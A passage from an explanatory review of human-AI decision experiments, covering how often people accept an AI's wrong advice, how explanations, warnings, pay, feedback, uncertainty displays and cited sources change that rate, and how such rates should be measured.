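Shared mistakes also made the tree about 12 points less accurate than advice on cases the AI got wrong. The tree does better overall only because the AI was right 77% of the time. In 100 average cases, it gains roughly eight correct answers where the AI was right and loses roughly three where the AI was wrong. That tradeoff is good if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it may be bad in a plant where confirming a wrong recommendation can cause an accident and rejecting a correct one only causes a delay.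 The tree also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set.

The tree's advantage over the AI alone depends on people being nearly as accurate as the AI. If people are right half the time and the AI 69% of the time, the same formula gives the tree an accuracy of only 59.5%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a gap of about that size between lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception, the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. Their method for combining the two used the model's answer unless its confidence was low, and was right 69.3% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's stated confidence poorly predicted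 which ones.

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly.

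The researchers interpret the difference as overreliance, but people did no worse on the model's wrong answers with the suggestions than without them. If the suggestions had led many people astray, their accuracy should have fallen. People did gain little where they most needed help. Better evidence of overreliance comes from the researchers' reading of individual answers, in which people tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

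The other method, subtask delegation, had the model split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered those where the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model assembled the final answer. Gains depended heavily on the type of question but not on whether the model had originally been right. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual searches, fell by 42 points on graduate-level science, and did not change on detecting deception. When asked to break down a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced subtasks about gardening rather than deception. These changes were measured on small batches of questions, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

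### Long runs of similar cases

People who judge dozens of near-identical cases may get bored and click through without paying attention, in which case the overreliance rate would partly measure boredom. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 biographies, divided into ten blocks of five. Each block contained exactly one wrong prediction, so they could track the overreliance rate from block to block. Half the participants did all 50 biographies in one sitting. The others received one block at a time through WhatsApp, with at least an hour between blocks.

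Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single-session group, time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, so people evidently put in less effort as they went on.

Splitting the work into short sessions didn't help. Overreliance rose just as quickly among people who worked in short sessions and saw explanations of the predictions, and it started about 11 points higher. It fell slightly in only one group, which worked in short sessions without explanations. Participants' comments at the end suggest that the breaks failed because people were annoyed at having so many sessions. The researchers also point out that people may come to trust an AI over time however the work is arranged, which would make the rise a real effect of using AI rather than a product of the experiment.

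The 47 participants were split into four groups, so each group's rate in a block is based on about a dozen answers, and a simpler comparison of participants' overall rates found no significant difference between the groups. But the tissue experiments offer some support for the rise over time. In those experiments, the AI made five errors in an earlier set of cases and five in a later set. Participants made more errors on the later five than on the earlier five in two of the experiments: in experiment 1, among those told nothing about accuracy, and in experiment 3, in both AI-assisted groups. Experiment 2 showed no clear change.

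The average overreliance rate over a session therefore depends on the session's length. Zhang and colleagues list earlier studies with 20 to 50 cases. If overreliance rises at roughly the rate they found, a 20-case study and an otherwise identical 50-case study would report averages several points apart.

### Pay and feedback

Researchers often offer a bonus for accuracy, hoping participants will take the task more seriously. Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Very few varied the payment to test its effect. One set of maze experiments that did so found that rewards affected overreliance. Another study found that the amount at stake made no difference to lay people's trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested. Kaur and colleagues note that such studies differ too much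 in task and outcome to support a general conclusion.

The usual bonus can also reward copying the AI. In one study in the review, participants gained five cents for a correct prediction and lost two cents for a wrong one. Suppose the AI in such a study is right 80% of the time and a participant working alone is right 65% of the time. Copying the AI would earn an average of 3.6 cents per case with no effort, while ignoring it and working carefully would earn about 2.6 cents. To earn more than they would by copying, participants would have to recognize which of the AI's answers are wrong, and people are generally poor at that. A larger bonus with the same structure might make a sensible participant copy more. To encourage people to look for errors, researchers would have to pay extra for catching them, as an employer might if one kind of mistake were especially costly.

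Feedback after each case should also affect overreliance, since people who learn that they have just followed bad advice can adjust. Several experiments have included feedback without testing its effect. In the beer and book review studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, participants learned at once whether each answer was right. In the rearrest study, participants learned the outcome for only the first 14 defendants, before any AI advice appeared. Neither comparison in the reanalysis was between people who got feedback and people who didn't, so the effect of feedback on the rate can't be separated from the effect of the task.

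The tissue experiments suggest a limit to what feedback could do, because people can know fairly accurately how often an AI errs and still fail to act on that knowledge in a particular case. Participants got feedback only during practice, yet more than 80% of the AI-assisted participants in experiment 3 said they had noticed errors. On average, they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 16.7%, but they still accepted about a third of its wrong labels.

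### Warnings and the direction of the error

The tissue task was deliberately easy. Each image showed a mixture of dark and light cells, and the colour in the majority decided the answer. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the ten that showed one particular 60/40 mixture. None of the errors came in the first ten images, because Vicente and Matute didn't want an early mistake to put people off the AI. That early run of good advice may have raised the rate.

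In experiment 1, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was told that 80% were correct, and a third was given no figure. When the AI was wrong, the first group gave its answer on 13% of trials, the second on 20% and the third on 29%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, though the order of the three rates is what one would expect if mentioning errors made people more careful. The firmest result was that the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only on the later five wrong-advice trials.

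In experiment 2, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes lowered the rate from 30% to 17%. Experiment 3 used the same warning and task with new participants, and the rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The main changes from experiment 2 were a third group that worked without AI and a notice telling people whether the AI was switched on, and it's hard to see why either would cancel the warning's effect. A one-sentence warning at the start of a session apparently can't be relied on to protect people while they use the AI.

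The warning may reduce errors more after the AI is removed. After 60 images, Vicente and Matute switched the AI off and had everyone sort another 25 alone. On the mixture that the AI had always got wrong, people who had never used it made errors 6% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used it without a warning and 15% for those who had used it with one. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people who had never used the AI. Following wrong advice can therefore teach people a mistake that they keep making without the AI, and overreliance rates don't measure these later errors.

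In experiment 1, people unexpectedly accepted more wrong labels when the AI called healthy tissue diseased (a false positive) than when it called diseased tissue healthy (a false negative). That would make sense in medicine, where missing a disease can be worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Vicente and Matute followed this up by randomly assigning people to an AI that made one kind of error or the other. In experiment 2, unwarned participants accepted 35% of false positives and 24% of false negatives, while warned participants accepted 15% and 19%. The type of error had no significant overall effect in experiment 2 or 3.

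This result may not hold in real work. The disease was invented, no patient could be harmed, and neither kind of error had worse consequences for participants than the other. A doctor, or an operator deciding whether an alarm is genuine, has strong reasons to treat the two errors differently.

### Several AIs that agree

Showing people more than one AI might expose errors, because when the AIs disagree, at least one is wrong. It might also add pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better*, each participant made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs, presented one after another with short written explanations. Each AI was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests, and the researchers kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

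The number of AIs made no clear difference to RSR, but agreement among them mattered a great deal. These are the rates of harmful switches with three AIs:

| Task | All three agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% |

When all three AIs agreed on a wrong income, people who had first answered correctly gave up that answer about four times in five, compared with two times in five when one AI dissented. With five AIs, the rate for income was 80% when all agreed, 49% with one dissenter and 32% with two. For reoffending and dating, RSR did not differ significantly among the five-AI panels. Participants rarely began with the right answer on a case that every AI got wrong, so each of these rates is based on few decisions per person.

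Following a unanimous panel was reasonable, since unanimous answers were more accurate. In the income task, people's final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Some participants described their reasoning as a majority vote, while others described something closer to social pressure, such as feeling they had to go along once a majority had formed. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not change how often people followed them.

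Agreement among advisers should count for less if they could have made the same mistake for the same reason. The trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who learned about incomes separately. Participants had no way to judge how much the trees' agreement should count. Someone who consults several chatbots trained on much the same text has a similar problem.

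### Imagined danger

In the single-AI rows of the first table, participants made harmful switches in 27% of cases when predicting reoffending, compared with 51% for income and 44% for dating. Participants predicting reoffending were first reminded that such predictions have serious consequences in real life, so the lower rate may be a sign that people are more careful when a decision seems dangerous. If they are, the rates from most experiments, which have low stakes, would be a cautious upper estimate for real work. But the tasks differ in other ways too. For example, people may feel more confident about crime than about American incomes in 1994.

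Two experiments with more dramatic settings suggest the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked lay participants to imagine controlling an armed drone. Participants decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random before they made a final choice. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their final choices were considerably less accurate than their first ones. Because the robot contradicted both right and wrong answers, the share of reversals is a switch fraction, not a rate of harmful switches.

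Robinette, Li and colleagues simulated a fire in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot first led each participant to a room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. An alarm then sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In further trials with a few people each, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave by the familiar route.

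These results suggest that a frightening scenario is not enough to make people reject a machine's advice. They don't measure the effect of danger, which would require comparing the same decision with and without it. The 100% rate in the main evacuation experiment is also not quite an overreliance rate, because each person made only one decision and the robot's exit was unfamiliar but not a dead end. Smoke, noise and uncertainty could increase reliance by giving people less time to think. Participants in both experiments may also have assumed that the researchers would not let anyone be harmed.

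### Advice against one's own information

In most of these experiments, participants have only a weak hunch to weigh against the AI's answer. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied people who had better grounds for disagreeing. Participants made decisions under uncertainty in a game played for real money, and the outcome also affected someone else. They had information about the situation and assessed it themselves before deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.

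Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed advice that contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, and concluded that merely knowing the advice came from an AI caused this. It often cost the participants money and had unwanted effects on the other party. "Overreliance" here means following advice against the evidence a person has, rather than following advice that turns out to be wrong. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by blind trust, because it excludes participants who reasonably trust a generally accurate AI on a case it gets wrong.

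This seems to conflict with the reanalysis of ten data sets, in which people who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. The difference may come from the measure or the setting. People can reject most of the advice they disagree with and still accept too much of it when their own information is good.

It is less certain that the AI label itself is responsible. A later online experiment used a simplified version of the same game, with advice from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the other half. People took the two kinds of advice about equally often, and time pressure made no significant difference. The simpler game and different participants might explain the discrepancy. But if the result holds, people who defer to an AI against their own information may be treating it much as they would any other adviser.

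## Rates when people choose to consult a chatbot

A chatbot gives advice only to people who ask for it. In experiments that work the same way, many participants solve a problem without asking, so they never see the wrong answer the AI would have given. The acceptance rate depends heavily on whether researchers count those trials.

### Which trials to count

Suppose 100 people each face one problem on which an assistant would give the wrong answer. Fifty ask it, and 40 of them submit its answer. The acceptance rate is 80% among people who asked and 40% among everyone. If 20 of the people who worked alone happen to make the same mistake, 60 of the 100 final answers match the assistant's wrong answer. The ordinary overreliance rate is then 60%, although a third of those 60 people never saw the assistant's answer.

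The 40% is the better estimate of how often people accept an assistant's error when they are free to ignore the assistant. The 80% covers only people who asked, so it would be a poor forecast for a product that shows its answer on every screen. People who ask differ from people who don't. They may know less about the problem, for instance, or trust AI more. If 30% of the 50 who worked alone would have accepted unrequested wrong advice, showing it to everyone would lead 55 of the 100 people to accept it.

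### Seven problems with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each participant answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think it costs ten.

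Participants with AI access had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a university laboratory, 121 of them without the chat window. The others consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

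This is the source of the "80%" in news reports such as Constantin's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026). Other accounts give 73%, the pooled figure for all three experiments (73.2%). The pooled figure is lower partly because it includes people whom Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers. Both percentages leave out trials on which the participant didn't consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 52.8% of the trials on which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they consulted it and accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of all such trials.

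The accuracy figures below cover all trials in each condition, whether or not people asked.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Excess error | Wrong advice followed, if asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14 points | 80% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 12 points | 80% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 19 points | 58% |

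The excess error of 14 points in the first experiment is far below the 80% acceptance rate, partly because people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of trials. If the chat window had no effect on the other trials, consulting it led to about 27 extra errors per 100 trials where people asked. People followed the wrong advice on 80 of those 100, so they would probably have been wrong on roughly 50 of them anyway. The likely reason is that the AI's scripted mistake was the same one people are tempted to make on their own.

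### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per problem and counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. Under time pressure, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% without AI, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with AI access (correct and incorrect advice combined). But participants who consulted the chatbot accepted wrong advice about as often under time pressure (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

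Shaw and Nave also divided these participants by how often they asked. Without a time limit, people who asked at least twice got 80.0% of problems right when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap fairly measures the AI's influence on them, because the software randomized when the AI was wrong. People who asked at most once got 51.5% right, but comparing them with the frequent users is riskier because frequent users trusted AI more and scored lower on need for cognition, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The two groups did equally well on a short intelligence test.

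In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They distinguished right from wrong advice better than the control group did, accepting 58% of wrong advice compared with 80%, and 92.2% of right advice compared with 87.6%. Yet the excess error was larger with the bonus and feedback (19 points) than without them (12 points), although this difference could be due to chance. Participants with the bonus and feedback solved many more problems unaided, so there were more problems they would have got right without the wrong advice.

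This experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without the money. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The conversations were compulsory, so the denominator problem doesn't arise. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

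When people got feedback after each conversation, advisers that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people apparently couldn't tell from the conversations which kind of adviser they had.

Some people were easy to mislead even when they received feedback. In the first of the four experiments, where everyone received feedback, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. On that question, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants. Across all three kinds of adviser, 82% of participants whose first answer was correct gave it up. This rate of harmful switches is high partly because people were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

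### Surrender or ordinary advice-taking

Shaw and Nave explain their results by extending the psychological theory that divides thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting System 3's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Shaw adds that human experts' advice, unlike AI's, usually contains signs of doubt that prompt people to question it.

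When a participant consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave scored following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these trials counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly. The experiments don't measure scrutiny directly, so following the advice would count as surrender even if a participant had studied the AI's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already reached the same wrong answer and wanted confirmation.

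The scoring also affects the time-pressure result. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender relative to offloading. Most of that change came from people who rejected the wrong advice but still answered incorrectly. The share of these trials rose by about 8 percentage points, while the share scored as offloading fell by about 12.

Some of the findings fit the theory. In the first experiment, people with AI access were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Across the experiments, wrong advice harmed people more if they trusted AI, and less if they scored high on need for cognition or intelligence. But the same pattern would appear if people were weighing advice from someone they believed to be competent. The drop in acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, from 80% to 58%, also looks like ordinary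 advice-taking, since it occurred when people could see the AI making mistakes.

A better test would record people's first answers and compare an AI with a human adviser who says the same things. Jones and colleagues did part of this and found that language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and other people 65% of the time, but the models may have argued better. A conversation was also much more persuasive than a one-line hint stating the answer. If people accepted AI answers without thinking, the hint should have worked about as well. "Cognitive surrender" is therefore best treated as a name for a high acceptance rate on problems of this kind, because nobody has yet measured the mental process behind it.

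### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, but in real work a person can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how AI advice affects that choice. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, asking six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

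The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. The model answered live in the first experiment, and participants in the others saw wrong answers recorded earlier. The advice appeared automatically in the fourth experiment in the series (the first experiment and its replication are 1a and 1b). In all the others, participants had to request it. In the conditions with stakes, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

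| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
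| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI access almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It made little difference whether people had to request the advice, probably because nearly everyone requested it. In experiment 3 without stakes, participants asked the AI about an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%, compared with about half in Shaw and Nave's work. This may be because Shaw and Nave used questions people could try to reason out, such as the price of a ball, rather than factual ones such as the colour of a turtle. When people ask this often, the overreliance rate over all trials is close to the rate over trials on which they asked.

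Excess error also depends on how researchers count "I don't know" answers. In experiment 3 without stakes, 40% of answers were wrong without AI and 87% were wrong with it, a rise of 47 points. Correct answers fell by only 17 points. The other 30 points came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know". A study that counted "I don't know" as an error would have reported an excess error of 17 points instead of 47.

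People were more confident but less accurate with AI. In experiment 2 without stakes, their confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Stakes helped somewhat, leading people with AI access to ask for advice less often and give more correct answers. In experiments 3 and 4, they also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues found no sign that AI access weakened the effect of stakes on admitting ignorance, contrary to their prediction. People with AI access still did badly under the payment rule. In experiment 3, they would have lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI and nothing for someone who always answered "I don't know."

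Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because nobody told participants that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia had reason to expect a correct answer, and someone who expects the AI to be right should answer instead of declining. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right on these same questions. The experiments show that people will drop "I don't know" for a wrong answer, but they can't show how much of this is unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause is trust in the AI, fewer perceived downsides to answering, or fluent wording that keeps people from noticing their own doubt.

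### Doubt, sources and contradictions

A chatbot that expresses doubt might help people notice their own doubts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. In the paper's own experiment, 192 lay participants answered eight hard medical questions with recorded answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

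None of these displays clearly reduced overreliance. People agreed with wrong answers 52% of the time without uncertainty information, 55% with a single score, 52% with scores for each step and 57% with shaded words. Each question had two options, so all four rates are near chance. Shading raised overall agreement, across right and wrong answers, from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information. Accuracy didn't improve in any group. One possible reason is that models often assign high confidence scores to wrong answers, so the displays may have given little warning where people needed it.

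Cited sources did better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In this experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with recorded chatbot answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What the answer included | Agreement when wrong | Agreement when right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 67% |
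| Explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Sources | 68% | 73% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |

Sources alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. Explanations raised agreement with both. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and many participants would therefore have been wrong without the chatbot.

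Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that put the share at about half. Although the answers were short and the contradictions were visible on the screen, people still agreed with these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

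### How often chatbots are really wrong

Shaw and Nave made their assistant give wrong answers about half the time, though the model's real error rate was probably far lower. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reproduces 2023 results from Hagendorff and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of 150 new problems of the same type and people solved 38%.

Multiplying the acceptance rate by the chatbot's error rate gives an estimate of how often people will accept its errors in practice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people consulted the AI and accepted its answer on 42% of the trials where it was wrong. At that rate, people would accept 21 errors per 100 problems from an AI that is wrong half the time, and fewer than two from one that is wrong 4% of the time. With the 4% error rate, access to the AI would raise average accuracy from 46% to about 69%, if people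 behaved as they did in the experiment.

People might not accept a real chatbot's errors as often as they accepted those of Shaw and Nave's assistant. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen an adviser give only correct answers were easier to persuade, so users of a very accurate chatbot may accept its rare mistakes more often. A real chatbot's mistakes would also be different, and people might find them easier or harder to spot. Shaw and Nave's assistant made an error that a good model rarely makes. In the 2023 results, people gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 almost never did.

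Researchers can avoid this problem by letting a chatbot make its own mistakes, but this gives them few mistakes to study. In a preliminary study for the experiment on sources, 16 people each used ChatGPT live on three questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13 (69%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

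## When explanations raise, leave or lower overreliance

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes only if wrong answers come with visibly worse reasons than right ones. For example, if an AI labels a beer review positive and highlights "great" in "not a great beer", anyone who reads the explanation can see the mistake.

In early experiments, people who saw explanations often made more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this could result from people simply following the AI more often, because in the studies they compared, the AI by itself was more accurate than people were with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

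### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI that was no better than its users. Crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, slightly below what people working alone had scored in pilot tests (87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT). On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. They learned after each case whether they had been right.

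About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw one of these explanations:

- One-answer explanations gave reasons only for the AI's answer. On the reviews, these were highlights on the words that had most influenced the model. On the LSAT, they were a sentence or two of argument.
- Two-answer explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice.
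- Adaptive explanations gave reasons for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

No available software could write reasonable arguments for the LSAT answers, so the researchers condensed arguments for the correct answers from a test-preparation book. The book had none for the wrong answers, so one of the researchers wrote them in the same tone and at the same length, which made them sound much like the others.

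People who saw the AI's confidence score but no explanation were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. People who saw one-answer explanations were right 88% of the time on beer reviews.

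When the AI was right, one-answer explanations tended to make people more accurate than the confidence score alone did. When the AI was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, which suggests that explanations made wrong advice more persuasive. On book reviews, however, they made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and that participants learned from the feedback to rely on the AI less.

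Their significance tests cover overall accuracy rather than these separate results, and overall accuracy changes little when overreliance changes. Only eight of the 50 reviews came with wrong advice, so a five-point drop in accuracy on those eight would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points. The experiment also doesn't compare explanations with an answer alone, because every group with AI advice saw a confidence score.

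Few participants used the explanations to look for errors. Of those who mentioned using them, 17% on the review tasks and 2% on the LSAT said they had checked the AI's reasoning. One noticed that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious, as designers of explanations hope users will. On the reviews, about 30% said they had used the highlights to read faster, which is risky when the AI highlights praise in the opening sentence of a review that ends with a complaint.

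When a researcher, rather than the AI, chose which phrases to highlight in beer reviews, the share of participants who called the explanations useful rose from 38% to 53%, but participants were not significantly more accurate.

Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among its 25 least confident answers. People still had to work out which of those 25 to reject, because the other 18 were right and rejecting them all would have caused more errors than it fixed.

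### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In their account, people choose, not necessarily consciously, whether to rely on the AI by weighing the effort of finding the right answer against what they gain from being right. They accept the AI's answer if the effort doesn't seem worthwhile.

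They describe this cost-benefit model in words, but simple arithmetic captures most of it. Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time and that a right answer is worth B to the participant. Accepting the AI's answer without looking earns 0.8 × B on average and takes almost no effort. Finding the right answer earns B, so it is worth doing only if

effort of finding the right answer < 0.2 × B

People can find the right answer by doing the task themselves or by checking the explanation, whichever is easier. If the task is easy, they will catch the AI's errors without an explanation. If the task is hard and the explanation is just as hard to follow, they will accept the AI's answer with or without the explanation. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when doing the task is too much work but checking the explanation isn't. A larger benefit for answering correctly should also reduce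 overreliance, because it makes more effort worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, a coloured line showed the AI's path through the maze, and the line went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants got feedback during practice and saw the AI make mistakes, but they got no feedback in the main part.

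| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), and answer alone or with a highlighted path | The path lowered it in the largest mazes only |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted path or the same path written out in words | Lower with the highlighted path than with the written one |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the AI's illegal step was | 0% in a group of 15 who saw the illegal step marked |
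| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with higher pay |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to see an explanation | Not the outcome measured |

In study 1, people who saw only the AI's answer followed wrong advice much more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Adding the highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes but lowered overreliance in large ones. The estimated effect in medium mazes was about half as big as in large ones and could have been due to chance, so it isn't clear how hard a task must be before explanations help. The path also raised overall accuracy in large mazes, so people weren't simply rejecting more of the advice.

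The written paths in study 2 were lists of steps such as "left, up, right, up". They contained the same information as the coloured line, but people had to trace each step through the maze. People given a written path followed wrong advice about as often as people given only the answer, whatever the size of the maze. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation increases overreliance by making an AI seem more trustworthy.

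Study 3 used the largest mazes and made the AI's mistakes harder to miss. For 16 people, the line stopped where it crossed a wall. For another 15, the line continued but turned blue after the wall, and none of them followed any wrong advice. With so few people, the share of people in general who would sometimes follow such advice could still be as high as about 18%. The researchers recruited these two groups separately and compared them with participants from the earlier studies, instead of assigning everyone at random.

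The 0% rate shows that overreliance isn't inevitable, because people can reject advice when they see that it is wrong. It is less useful as a guide to design. The software has to identify where the AI broke the rules to turn the line blue, and software that can do this could withhold the answer without human review.

In study 4, each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If participants expected the AI to be right 80% of the time, finding the right exit themselves instead of copying the AI would earn them an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the low rate and ten cents more at the high rate. Overreliance was lower at the high rate, but the estimated effect of the highlighted path was more than twice that of the fiftyfold rise in pay. Making the AI's errors easier to see may therefore reduce overreliance more than paying people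 to look for them.

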